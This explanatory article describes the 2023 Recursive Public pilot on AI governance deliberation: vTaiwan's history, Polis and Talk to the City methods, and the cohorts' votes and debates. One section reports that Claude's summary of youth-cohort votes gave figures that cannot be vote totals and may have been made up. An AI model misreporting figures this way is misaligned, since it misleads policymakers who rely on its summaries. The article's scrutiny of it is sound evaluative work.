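# The Recursive Public: vTaiwan and Chatham House's 2023 pilot of public deliberation on AI

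## What was the Recursive Public, and who set it up?

The Recursive Public was a 2023 pilot in which members of the public deliberated, mostly online, about how to govern artificial intelligence. Three organisations ran it: vTaiwan, a volunteer-run consultation process in Taiwan; Chatham House, a policy institute in London; and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation that works between the United States and Britain. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for it. Some participants proposed priorities for AI governance, while others discussed only whether an AI system's answers on human rights should vary with local law and culture.

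*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), the team's report, gives the number of participants as around a thousand. The team wanted to test what it called recursion, meaning that the results of one deliberation feed into later deliberations and decisions.

### OpenAI's terms

The money came from Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that OpenAI's nonprofit announced on 25 May 2023. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to build a working prototype, involve at least 500 people, release its code under an open-source licence and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI planned to name the winners on 14 July, which left the teams about fourteen weeks. There were nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic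 inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside specialists in democratic governance chose the winners.

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then reaches a decision by a transparent method. It limited the grants to questions about how models behave, because it could then compare a model that followed a group's recommendation with one that did not. It also asked applicants to guard against "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show. OpenAI said it cared less about the answers than about improving the process. The decisions would not be binding, at least for the time being, so a team could meet all these terms without changing anything OpenAI did.

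### vTaiwan and its record

vTaiwan grew out of a protest. In the spring of 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, which they accused the government of negotiating in secret. This was the Sunflower Movement. Programmers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded hackers, built the protesters' communications network, as the European Democracy Hub recounts in a case study of Taiwan's civic technology. That December a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a g0v hackathon and, according to Participedia, asked for volunteers to create a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. vTaiwan was the result.

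vTaiwan divides its normal process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Someone, often a government agency, brings a problem. The organisers collect opinions online, then bring the affected parties together in a meeting, which they stream live while facilitators read comments from online viewers aloud to the room. Whatever agreement comes out of this goes to the government as the basis for a law or regulation. Volunteers publish transcripts and summaries throughout, a practice that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, called a radical approach to transparency.

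The main tool for the opinion stage is Polis, which the Recursive Public also used. Participants read short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. The organisers supply a few seed statements, but anyone can add more for the others to vote on. Participants cannot reply to one another. Audrey Tang, a g0v hacker who became Taiwan's digital minister, told the journalist Chris Horton that this gives trolls much less reason to troll (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, MIT Technology Review, 2018). Participants also see a map that places people who vote alike close together, so they can tell which statements win support on both sides of an argument.

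The best-known case is Uber. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes it as the first test of the process, in August 2015. The issue was whether UberX, a service in which private drivers carry paying passengers, should obey the same laws as taxi and car-hire firms. The original consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked people to begin each statement with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements, and not to ask questions. It also told them that the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond to the results.

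Within days the voters had split into two camps, and the one against Uber was about twice the size of the other. According to MIT Technology Review, members of both camps then began writing statements that might win votes from the other side, about issues such as passenger safety and liability insurance. Seven statements won almost universal approval. One was that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and another was that a driver should be free to work for several fleets. Tang took the seven into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along the same lines.

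The dispute continued past the point where retellings often end. In December 2016 the legislature sharply raised the fines for unlicensed ride-sharing, over Uber's objections, as Fortune reported in *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). After its fines mounted, Uber suspended its service for two months and resumed it only after talks with the authorities (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*). The fines were consistent with the consultation, whose participants had asked for registration and fair rules, but they suggest that agreement among the voters on Polis fell short of a settlement with the company. Even so, unlike the 2023 pilot, the Uber consultation involved a ministry that had a rule to write and that the organisers could press for an answer.

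vTaiwan's website, in a version from December 2023, counts more than 28 cases and says that 80% of them led to "decisive government action", a phrase it does not define. The independent evidence is less favorable. Horton followed up a case on online alcohol sales, over which the finance ministry, merchants and social groups had been deadlocked for about four years. In the spring of 2016, some 450 people used vTaiwan to work out a compromise within weeks: a handful of approved sellers, payment by credit card only, and collection at convenience stores, where staff could keep alcohol from children. The government wrote this into a bill and sent it to parliament. A new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. Sending a bill to parliament is arguably decisive action, but it changed nothing for people who sold or bought alcohol. The 80% is probably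 best read as the share of cases in which officials did something substantial, rather than the share in which the rules changed.

Jason Hsu, who helped to create vTaiwan and later sat in the legislature, told Horton that it was "a tiger without teeth", because the government had no duty to heed it. The Computational Democracy Project, which looks after Polis, says that a government unit runs vTaiwan and that agency staff must take part, but Horton's reporting and vTaiwan's own history both describe a community project that officials could ignore. The number of cases also casts doubt on the headline figure. vTaiwan was already claiming an 80% success rate from 26 cases in August 2018, so it added only a few cases in the next five years. Hsu later said that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. Beth Noveck, a scholar of public participation who had admired vTaiwan, quotes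 his remark in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* She wrote that the news confirmed what she had long feared.

vTaiwan's own history of the project gives a similar but gentler account. It says vTaiwan was productive from 2015 to 2019, after which many contributors went to work for the government, the group lost its official counterparts, and a few people kept up the weekly meetings. The OpenAI project revived the community in July 2023. vTaiwan also had a practical reason to apply for the grant. Its notes from a meeting on 8 June 2023 to plan the application list as a "root problem" that no engineer was regularly maintaining the system and that there was no money to pay one. The notes proposed using the grant to bring an engineer back. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a later vTaiwan with five to seven active volunteers and still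 no direct government backing.

### The partners and the team

vTaiwan brought a method and a reputation, and Chatham House brought access to policymakers. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, had an AI taskforce with members from more than twenty countries. Alex Krasodomski, also known as Krasodomski-Jones, co-led its work on new models of digital governance and later edited a collection of essays on the subject, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). The AI Objectives Institute, which does not appear in the June application, supplied the pilot with Talk to the City, a tool that uses language models to group statements by meaning.

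Several members of the team had done this sort of work before. Shu-Yang Lin was an early contributor to vTaiwan and co-founded the Public Digital Innovation Space, a unit within the Taiwanese government. Flynn Devine had helped found the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly that presented a declaration to the COP26 climate conference. Carl Miller had co-founded a centre for the analysis of social media at Demos, a British think tank where Krasodomski had also worked. The report's other authors were Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui of vTaiwan, Bruno Marnette and Rowan Wilkinson. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) lists Cheng Peng, another vTaiwan member, among the speakers at the grantees' demonstration day that September.

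### What the team proposed

The project took its name from a term used by the anthropologist Christopher Kelty. In a 2008 book on free software, Kelty described programmers who build and maintain the tools that hold their community together, and called such a group a recursive public. Such a group responds to those in power by building working alternatives, where another group might petition or protest. The idea had reached vTaiwan well before OpenAI's call. In *vTaiwan*, Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2018) described the culture of the process as that of a recursive public.

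The application gave "recursive" a second meaning. Deliberations like vTaiwan's had usually ended at a formal moment of consensus, and the team thought this a poor fit for a technology that keeps changing. They proposed a discussion with no fixed end. At intervals the organisers would take a "snapshot" of opinion, showing majority and minority views and the statements that bridged them, and feed it back so that participants could refine their positions or change their minds. The team planned two snapshots, for 6 October and 24 November 2023. Devine and colleagues later made the criticism more sharply, calling existing deliberations "monolithic" because they had one issue, one group of participants, one period of time and one output. Kelty had used "recursive" for a public that maintains its own tools, while the pilot used it for carrying results from one discussion to the next, and a project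 could do either without the other.

The work had two tracks. Track One was about how a recursive public could help people discuss the responsible use of AI. According to the planning notes from June, the team expected this to be harder than the Uber case because AI affects most parts of life and falls under several ministries, whereas it was fairly clear who had a stake in Uber. The people such discussions most often miss are also the least able to join online, and the notes suggest reaching them through social workers, libraries and community centres.

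Track Two covered the reverse question of what AI could do for deliberation. Chatham House was to lead a discussion among experts on where existing forms of public participation fall short and whether AI might help, for instance with translation, facilitation, or preparing people who are new to a subject. In June, vTaiwan's volunteers had more specific ideas, including a chatbot called "Critical Friend" that would help people work out what they thought before they voted, and a way to trace each participant's contribution through to a draft bill and the final outcome.

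The team warned in advance that people might have less reason to take part because no government had committed to act on the result. They hoped to make up for this by stressing the influence the work might have, and they planned to present it around the British government's AI summit that autumn.

The organizers took the subject of the deliberation word for word from OpenAI's list of eight questions: "What principles should guide AI when handling topics that involve both human rights and ..."

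The team gave three reasons for choosing the question. Policymakers cared about it. It suited vTaiwan's method, while testing whether that method could find agreement on something so contested. And it called for a conversation that compared countries, which the project meant to try out. The team also thought the answer would help developers. International agreement on regulating technology was sparse and slow, so in the short term companies would probably face a patchwork of national rules and have to decide how much a product should differ between users.

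This question came first in the application. By the time the pilot began, the team had added an agenda-setting round before it, with a broader question. The wording appears in the programme for Lin's talk at a conference held by mySociety (2024), a British civic technology charity: "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" OpenAI had written the narrower question, but participants could choose the subjects in this round.

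## How did the process work, and did its rounds feed one another?

Devine and colleagues describe the pilot as six steps:

1. Recruit several communities.
2. Ask them online what AI governance should put first.
3. Summarise the answers, using both human analysts and AI.
4. Take a contentious subject into a second, narrower deliberation, the "deep dive".
5. Summarise the deep dive in the same way.
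6. Send the results to OpenAI, return them to all the communities, and publish them.

Each step is meant to provide input for the next. But in the team's published results, the international cohort set the agenda, while the youth and Taiwan cohorts did the deep dive. So most of the people who discussed local law and culture had not discussed priorities.

### Recruitment

The team counted 528 people in the international cohort, 327 in the youth cohort and 212 in Taiwan, or 1,067 in all. It spent no money on recruitment and relied partly on snowballing, in which people who hear of a project pass the invitation on. It recruited the international cohort through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and the Democracy Network. On the sign-up form, vTaiwan and Chatham House warned that deliberations would be in English. The youth cohort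 came from a global youth network based at Chatham House. In Taiwan, the organisers used their contacts and social media, and approached important stakeholders directly.

Devine and colleagues give a demographic breakdown only for the international cohort. Its members came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK. About 65% were male, and 65% were between 25 and 54. Of the members, 21% came from academia and education, 15% from technology and 10% from the non-profit sector. About 52% worked in or around AI, although most placed themselves about halfway between newcomer and expert.

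This is not a cross-section of the world, and the team did not intend it to be. In their application, vTaiwan and Chatham House argued that new users often lack the skills to take part well in such a short project, and that starting with people who already knew how deliberation worked was better. Devine and colleagues add a defence from vTaiwan's practice, which they call "voices in the room". On this view, a process is legitimate if everyone with an important stake is present, whatever their share of the population. In the Uber case, that meant Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers.

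The defence fits Taiwan best, because the organisers there sought out particular groups. It fits the international cohort less well, because the open invitation sent through newsletters brought in whoever read them, and nobody had listed the stakeholders in the future of AI to check the sign-ups against. A deliberation that includes the relevant groups can show which positions people hold and why, but the percentage who agree with a statement still depends on how many people from each group took part.

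The headcount is uncertain too. Devine and colleagues also write that "700+ people" took part in the digital consultations, without explaining the difference from 1,067. They count all 327 members of the youth cohort as participants in its online discussion, so most of the gap is probably in the international cohort. Perhaps 528 people signed up for that cohort and only some of them voted. Taiwan's figures don't quite match either. According to vTaiwan's *9/24 逐字稿整理*, a transcript of the face-to-face meeting in Taipei on 24 September 2023, 188 people had voted online by then. In the report, another 36 joined afterwards, which would make the total 224, not 212.

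### The online rounds

All three cohorts used Polis, starting from seed statements the team wrote to represent a range of views. Moderators could remove statements that were harmful, off-topic, aimed at particular people or likely to derail the discussion. They logged each decision. For the deep dive, the team prepared learning material with help from experts in several fields.

Taiwan's round took the most preparation. Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui, who co-hosted the Taipei meeting, told participants that OpenAI's question was very abstract and came with few concrete cases. So vTaiwan's volunteers spent their Wednesday meetups collecting ideas, and interviewed academics in law and the social sciences. They turned the results into a reading pack and 30 seed statements. The 188 voters added 45 more statements, bringing the total to 75, and cast more than 4,500 votes. On average, each person voted on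 about 24 statements, roughly a third of the total. The youth cohort's deep dive was much quicker, lasting two days.

### Grouping people and grouping ideas

Polis groups people using only their votes, without analysing the wording of the statements. It starts from a table of votes with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. With hundreds of statements, each person is a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so the software first reduces these to a few that preserve most of the differences between voters. One standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the line along which the points spread out most. The software then applies k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop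 changing.

This worked less well for the agenda-setting round. The question was so open that voters did not separate into distinct camps. The team still had 389 statements to make sense of, so it used Talk to the City, which groups ideas.

Talk to the City uses a language model to extract the main arguments from what people wrote and put them into a uniform style. The software converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clustering algorithms then group arguments with similar embeddings, and a language model generates a label and a summary for each cluster. Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute demonstrated the tool on the pilot's data to Taiwan's digital ministry, in a meeting recorded in the ministry's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Turan explained that the model has to find what distinguishes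 a cluster as well as its theme, since otherwise "every cluster will be about the Internet and AI".

An invented example shows how the two methods can divide the same material differently. Suppose six people vote on four statements:

1. The law should make AI companies disclose their training data.
2. AI companies should decide for themselves what training data to disclose.
3. The law should cap the energy that AI data centres use.
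4. AI companies should decide for themselves how much energy to use.

Count "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0.

| Voter | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Position on main line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| E | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| F | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |

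The last column gives each voter's position from principal component analysis, which here adds the votes on statements 1 and 3, subtracts the votes on 2 and 4, and halves the result. This number captures 88% of the variation in the table. When k-means is set to find two groups, it puts A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. Reading the statements shows that the first group wants legal rules and the second does not.

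Talk to the City would ignore the votes at this stage. Statements 1 and 2 are about training data, and statements 3 and 4 are about energy, so it would probably produce one cluster for each subject. Each cluster would contain a statement and its near opposite. A decision-maker would learn what people had talked about, but would have to go back to the votes to find that they disagreed about the role of the law.

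The team combined the two kinds of information by using votes to choose which statements went on the map. It kept a statement only if more than five people had voted on it and at least 75% of them had given the same answer, whether "agree" or "disagree". This filter reduced the 389 statements to 250. It would remove all four statements in the invented example, because no answer gets more than three of the six votes. The map therefore left out the most evenly disputed statements, so when Devine and colleagues call some of its clusters "divisive", they are comparing subjects on which people mostly agreed with one another.

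The team hoped that grouping ideas would bring out concerns that many people share but few put first, and make minority opinions harder to overlook. The method may well help with shared concerns, but the 75% rule works against minority opinions, because a proposal supported by a third of voters would never reach the map.

An analyst with experience in AI governance wrote the final cluster descriptions, partly because the tool had given two of the clusters almost the same label. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that another analyst could legitimately have described the clusters differently.

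### The deep dive and the Taipei meeting

Only the Taiwan cohort followed its online round with a face-to-face meeting, which is a normal stage of vTaiwan's process. About 40 people attended. They included staff from the digital ministry, a member of the legislature, lawyers, academics, a medical worker who used language models on the job, and a product manager from the computer maker Asus. Others came from organisations for immigrants, Indigenous students, gay and lesbian people, and women. Some joined by video, and the organisers streamed the meeting on Facebook and YouTube.

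The meeting lasted about two and a half hours. Everyone gave their name, their background and one thing they hoped AI would do. The hosts then presented recent AI news and the Polis results. Next, the group discussed three subjects: privacy and data protection, discrimination and bias, and adaptation to local culture and rules. The hosts had chosen these because most of the 75 statements fell under them. The first two got a little over half an hour each, and the third got just over twenty minutes, although it was the closest to OpenAI's question.

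For each subject, the hosts displayed a few statements from Polis, usually ones voters had disagreed on, and asked people to respond to them or raise something new. They limited speaking time and called on people who had not yet spoken. Anyone who ran out of time could write in a shared document or on Slido, a website for audience questions, and the hosts read some of these comments aloud. The meeting ended without a vote, and Cui told the participants that it did not need to reach a firm answer that day.

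At the meeting, participants could explain their votes, which the software could only count. The hosts noted that 32% of voters had passed on a statement about whether a chatbot in China should exclude sensitive keywords. An AI ethics researcher reported usually passing when an issue was too complicated for a sentence or two. A participant from a human rights group had passed on many statements because the answer depended on conditions that the statements left out. So at least some of the passes came from people who had thought about the question and rejected how it was framed.

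### Summaries by Claude and by analysts

For the youth cohort's deep dive, the team gave the Polis results to Claude, Anthropic's language model. They asked it to sort the statements into themes, assess the level of agreement on each, write a report for non-technical readers, and suggest ways forward. Human analysts also summarised the deliberations. They read the Polis inputs and outputs, took part in face-to-face discussions and small workshops, and looked for points of agreement and division. They alone wrote the three-part summary of the Taipei meeting.

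The team kept both human and automated summaries for two reasons. The human summaries provided a check on the automated ones and an example for later ones to follow. They were also more likely to be accepted, since regulators and other official bodies were not used to trusting text from a language model. Quality was a lesser concern, because Devine and colleagues thought the language models of 2023 could already write summaries as good as their analysts' or better. They expected people to move gradually into a supervising role as trust grew.

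The Recursive Public reports "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and the analysts' earlier ones, but does not explain how they were compared. A stricter test would have had several analysts and several runs of Claude summarize the same votes without seeing each other's work, then measured how often they picked out the same themes.

### Chatham House's roundtables

The sixth step was to take the results to the people who might use them, and Chatham House's contacts mattered most at this step. The expert discussion it had planned for September 2023 seems to have gone ahead in some form. Cui told the Taipei meeting that OpenAI had declined or been unable to send anyone but had joined a roundtable in Britain. Devine and colleagues list an "expert group" among the communities they brought together, but it is not one of their three cohorts, and they give no date, attendance or findings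 for a roundtable.

Chatham House also held a panel with Google and the UN youth envoy's office on 11 October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. The session page, IGF's *Community-driven Responsible AI* (2023), includes a plan to try Polis with the audience and publish the results in the session summary. The summary contains no Polis results, and nothing on the page connects the panel with the Recursive Public. The page is evidence that Chatham House was interested in Polis, but not that experts fed their views into the pilot.

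### Did one round feed another?

Devine and colleagues describe a recursive process as one that carries results from one deliberation to the next. Such a process also keeps taking up new issues, links deliberations into chains so that very large numbers of people can contribute, and adapts its outputs to different audiences.

In a recursive process, the results of one round should change what happens in another, but the pilot's agenda-setting did not determine the subject of its deep dive. The team had copied the deep-dive question from OpenAI's list into its application in June, before anyone had voted on priorities. When the international cohort did vote, the map of its statements showed the most division over geopolitics, international governance, and democratisation and security. None of these became the subject of a deep dive. The fourth of the six steps was meant to move a contentious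 subject on to closer discussion, but the pilot did not choose its question that way.

The software did not connect the cohorts either. In *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, another transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry (moda), Cui said that Talk to the City had received only the international track's English-language data, which Chatham House had mainly handled. As far as Cui knew, nobody had yet added the results from Taiwan. The team did not experiment with machine translation during the pilot. Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute later confirmed that the tool did not yet have the "recursive loop" that would let it support a conversation as it developed.

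The clearest feedback was in Taiwan. The online votes supplied the three subjects for the Taipei meeting and the statements shown on the screen. Afterwards 36 more people added their opinions online, and Devine and colleagues observed that the points for discussion had narrowed. The online discussion and the meeting fed into each other, but within a single consultation, and vTaiwan had used online votes to prepare meetings since the Uber case. The return to Polis afterwards is more interesting, but without a comparison of the votes before and after, it is hard to tell whether the meeting changed anyone's mind or only drew more people to the website.

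The analysts also sent summaries of the deep dive back to its participants. The application had proposed tracking how agreement changed from one snapshot to the next. Devine and colleagues report no such comparison, but they say feedback should make it possible to check agreement over time.

The team called the pilot a proof of concept and wrote that it would need a longer period to "truly test how outputs from one process can feed into another". It also proposed automating the missing connection between processes with software that would detect a new agenda item and immediately suggest questions for a narrower deliberation. At OpenAI's demonstration day in September, the team had described its aim as infrastructure for connecting separate processes and said that its cohorts were still at different stages.

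Lack of time is a fair explanation for much of this. The grant allowed about fourteen weeks, and team members spent between a fifth and a half of their working hours on the project. With a few more months, they could have run another deep dive on a topic the international cohort had raised. But the first one's topic would still have come from OpenAI's list, because the application form asked each team to name its question before any public consultation.

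## What did participants agree on, and where did they divide?

The international cohort agreed on most of the 389 statements it voted on about what should be top of the agenda for AI. Devine and colleagues report that 307 (79%) reached firm consensus, meaning at least 70% agreement, and 171 (44%) reached 90%. The cohorts that discussed local law and culture agreed on less, and the amount varied greatly between them. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements reached 70%, while in the youth cohort only two statements did.

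### Priorities for AI governance

Devine and colleagues report the votes on six popular statements, shortened here. The percentages exclude people who passed, because the team did not publish how many did.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educate people about the benefits, limits and biases of generative AI | 77 | 3 | 96% |
| Include civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation | 83 | 4 | 95% |
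| Consider AI's energy demands and physical infrastructure | 68 | 5 | 93% |
| Use laws and regulation to make AI use transparent | 75 | 6 | 93% |
| Spend less time discussing how to moralise AI | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| AI could help produce scarce resources more efficiently | 47 | 5 | 90% |

Most of these are easy to support, because nobody had to say who would pay for the education or what companies would have to disclose. The statement about moralising could be a complaint about giving AI moral rules, or about people lecturing one another. In the same round, participants agreed that regulation should reflect many traditions of moral philosophy, which would surely take more discussion of morality. None of these six statements drew more than 87 "agree" and "disagree" votes combined, though the cohort had 528 members.

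The team's idea map has nine clusters. Agreement was widest in three: digital rights, AI and power, and "conservationism", the team's name for concern about AI's environmental footprint. Under digital rights, participants wanted companies to ask permission before training models on people's data, pay for that data, and report on the safety of their models. Under AI and power, they worried that AI would concentrate power in companies or the state, and some proposed public funding and changes to intellectual property law so that more organisations could build AI. Those concerned about the environmental footprint asked for risk assessments and less electronic waste.

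Two more clusters were about nature, one on using AI against climate change, poaching and logging, and one on building AI to respect all living things. Together with conservationism, they make up a third of the clusters. But the map shows statements rather than people, and a few keen contributors can write many statements.

Participants voted against a world government, a global AI agency, and proposals to put all AI development inside one company or state body, but they supported a permanent global forum on AI regulation. Devine and colleagues give no vote counts for these positions, and international governance was one of the map's more divisive clusters. On geopolitics, participants warned of an AI arms race, especially between the United States and China, and wanted to prevent it.

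At OpenAI's demonstration day, the team said the cohort had been much more divided over whether to pursue superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether to focus on existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Tang found a similar split in a separate Polis consultation in 2023. Voters there divided most over the statement that warnings of AI possibly killing everyone are hype that damages the debate. One group rejected the statement, while another thought it was the main point to communicate.

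Neither subject has a cluster on the team's map, probably because its 75% threshold excluded the most disputed statements. A policymaker who looked only at the map would not learn that participants disagreed about existential risk.

The 75% threshold was also weak for statements with few votes, and a statement needed only six to qualify. If six people each flipped a coin to choose "agree" or "disagree", at least five would have to give the same answer for the statement to pass. This happens in 14 of the 64 equally likely outcomes, so a statement on which nobody had an opinion would get onto the map about 22% of the time. With 20 voters, the chance falls to about 4%.

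The team highlighted statements on the map by a stricter standard, 90% agreement among at least ten votes, which people voting by coin flip would meet only about 2% of the time. The statements in the table had far more votes, so chance cannot explain their majorities. The results are less certain for statements that few people saw, and Devine and colleagues do not say how many of those there were. They also give no minimum number of votes for the 307 statements that reached firm consensus. The AI Objectives Institute's page about its tool, *Talk to the City*, links to a public version of the map that readers can filter by level of consensus, but raising the percentage does little to make up for a small number of voters.

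Grouping comments by meaning can also hide disagreement in practice. In vTaiwan's chat channel, a contributor described trying the same tool in November 2023 on 500 comments from a government participation website. The tool had not put the comments opposing same-sex marriage in their own cluster.

### The youth cohort on local law and culture

The team's analysts found the youth cohort split roughly in half between universal principles and local variation. The votes on individual statements suggest a less clear-cut division. Devine and colleagues give four statements, again shortened here, with percentages that exclude passes.

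| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights | 74 (28%) | 195 (72%) |
| In very religious countries, AI tools should reflect religious traditions | 144 (58%) | 106 (42%) |
| ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should differ by country | 55 (21%) | 207 (79%) |
| AI should not make decisions when there is an ethical dilemma | 102 (74%) | 36 (26%) |

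Large majorities opposed having AI vary its answers on women's rights or follow the laws of countries that disregard human rights. Yet most of those who took a side on whether AI should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries said it should. Of only 327 people, 207 voted against varying the answers on women's rights and 144 voted for reflecting religious traditions, so at least 24 did both, and probably many more. These people do not fit neatly on either side of the analysts' split. Perhaps they thought an AI system should respect local customs until those customs conflict with someone's rights, but the published votes do not show where they would set that limit.

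Devine and colleagues present all four statements as examples of division. But on three of them, more than 70% of those who took a side took the same one, which is hard to reconcile with only two statements in the round reaching firm consensus. The team may have included passes in the total, which would lower the percentages, or counted only agreement, which would exclude statements that most people rejected. Either way, the figure of two understates how much the cohort agreed. The total number of statements is also uncertain. Devine and colleagues give 51 in their summary and 59 in their account of the deep dive, where they say 54 received at least ten votes.

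### The numbers in Claude's summary

Claude sorted the youth cohort's statements into three themes:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

These figures cannot be vote totals. The themes cover 54 statements, which is also how many received at least ten votes, so they should include the four quoted above. But Claude's table has only 203 "disagree" votes, while the statement on women's rights alone had 207. The four quoted statements received 919 "agree" and "disagree" votes combined. Claude's table has 925, which would leave six for the other 50 statements. Claude may have counted only some of the votes or made the numbers up. Devine and colleagues do not explain the figures or mention the discrepancy.

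Claude's written summary does not match the table either. It lists universal principles as the theme with the most consensus, but in Claude's figures 77% of the votes on that theme were "agree", compared with 93% for careful regulation. Universal principles had the most "agree" votes, so Claude may have ranked the themes by the number of "agree" votes rather than the percentage.

The team's claim of "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and the analysts' is fair on the main division, since both include support for universal principles and for local variation. But matching themes don't show that the numbers are right, and a policymaker would probably use them to judge how much support each position had.

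Claude also proposed some compromises. One was to base AI's ethical principles on international human rights law and use cultural expertise to apply them locally. Another was to let people configure AI for local use, except where this would violate "core" values. Both fit the votes on women's rights and religion fairly well, but Claude based them on those results, and Devine and colleagues report no later vote on them.

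### Taiwan's votes and the arguments in Taipei

In Taiwan, only two of the 75 statements reached 90% agreement. At the Taipei meeting, which vTaiwan transcribed, one of the hosts showed the five statements with the most support and called them fairly neutral. They were about keeping the development of AI open and neutral, making models understandable, and not training them on customers' data or in ways that invade privacy. Participants divided most evenly over a statement about what AI should do when a comedian uses it to write a joke about LGBTQ people.

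The discussion of privacy showed why a rule against using customers' data would be difficult to apply. A medical worker pointed out that a model for hospitals has to learn from patients' records. A lawyer replied that a hospital could keep its patients' data in a separate database instead of putting it into a system open to the public. A product manager who had worked on AI for surveillance said that Taipei publishes footage from its street cameras and encourages developers to use it, although passersby do not know they are being filmed.

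Others doubted that asking for consent would be enough. A participant from a human rights group asked what happens when someone withdraws consent after a company has already trained a model on the data. A g0v member said that removing information from a model may not be as simple as deleting a database record, and suggested listing the existing rights that AI makes hard to enforce. An AI ethics researcher objected that apps ask permission to share data with "third parties" whom users cannot identify.

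An entrepreneur was even more pessimistic, predicting that AI would soon be able to break into any database, that the courts would be overwhelmed, and that in the end only AI's control of itself could protect people. The researcher doubted that regulation was that hopeless and wanted companies to at least disclose what they had trained their models on. The team's analysts concluded that most participants wanted new rules on data and privacy but disagreed about the limits on using data.

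Participants disagreed mainly about whether AI should refuse the comedian's request for a joke or only add a warning. The g0v member had voted against refusal because a sociologist studying prejudice might make the same request. A comedian could pose as a sociologist, so the AI could not tell the two apart. The human rights participant added that outside researchers need to ask for such material when they test a system for bias. An academic who enjoyed American political satire thought that crude-looking jokes often make a serious point, and that a blanket ban might do little more than make the company look respectable. The convenor of an Indigenous students' organisation was more worried about the harm, because comedians have large audiences and some people cannot tell their jokes from facts. The convenor said fellow students had picked up false ideas about Indigenous people, mostly from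 the internet.

An employee of the digital ministry observed that someone would still have to decide which subjects need a warning. The lawyer did not want OpenAI to decide, arguing that it had neither the ability nor the standing to define a stereotype. Songs about picking tea, for example, may strike one member of Taiwan's Hakka minority as a cliché and another as part of the group's identity. The lawyer wanted the state to give the public ways to settle such questions, and companies to follow the result. The ministry employee was not confident that a government would judge any better, and thought the courts were too slow. The AI ethics researcher preferred that AI offer two or three views on political and cultural questions. But the human rights participant warned against excusing companies altogether, because under international guidelines they are increasingly expected to prevent their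 products from violating human rights.

According to the analysts, most participants agreed that AI companies should not determine what is biased, but disagreed about who should have the final say. The transcript fits this description fairly well.

Participants sometimes found prejudice in the statements. One participant, writing as a new immigrant, did not want AI to always group new immigrants with labourers and foreign workers. A member of an immigrants' organisation replied in a written comment that the prejudice came from the participant, not from AI. The commenter argued that migrant workers are new immigrants too, and that the participant was trying to escape one stereotype by looking down on another group.

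The lawyer separated convenience from human rights when discussing adaptation to local culture. A tool that always produces a white Western gown when asked for a picture of a wedding dress is not much use to many people outside the West, so the company has a commercial reason to improve it. Human rights are harder because they are supposed to be the same everywhere.

The academic who had defended satire was wary of a statement about following local norms. The academic argued that China promotes the idea that each country should have its own norms as an alternative to universal human rights, and asked whether respecting local norms in a country that outlaws homosexuality would mean that an AI system should treat gay people as criminals. The academic also pointed out that the Chinese state, not its citizens, chooses which keywords to censor, and that foreign companies must accept its system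 before they can enter the market, so "local norms" may be the government's norms, whatever the public thinks.

The medical worker suggested letting communities write their own rules for moderating content, as users of Taiwan's online bulletin boards do, and revise them as society changes. For example, an AI that identified two people on Twitter as a gay couple might have put them in danger ten years before Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage, but might do no harm ten years after. Another academic liked the principle but doubted it would work for a global company. The bulletin boards had developed their rules slowly in small communities, whereas political and commercial interests would try to influence the rules for a whole country's AI.

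The ministry employee proposed a switch that would let each user choose whether to see answers adapted to a particular place or culture. The analysts recorded this as the session's consensus, writing that most participants thought it better for users to be able to switch the output. The transcript does not support that, because after the employee proposed the switch, a host repeated the idea and no later speaker endorsed it. Some participants may have supported it in written comments. The proposal would not answer the objection about censorship, because a government that controls what its citizens can read could also insist on controlling the switch.

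### Does agreement fade as questions narrow?

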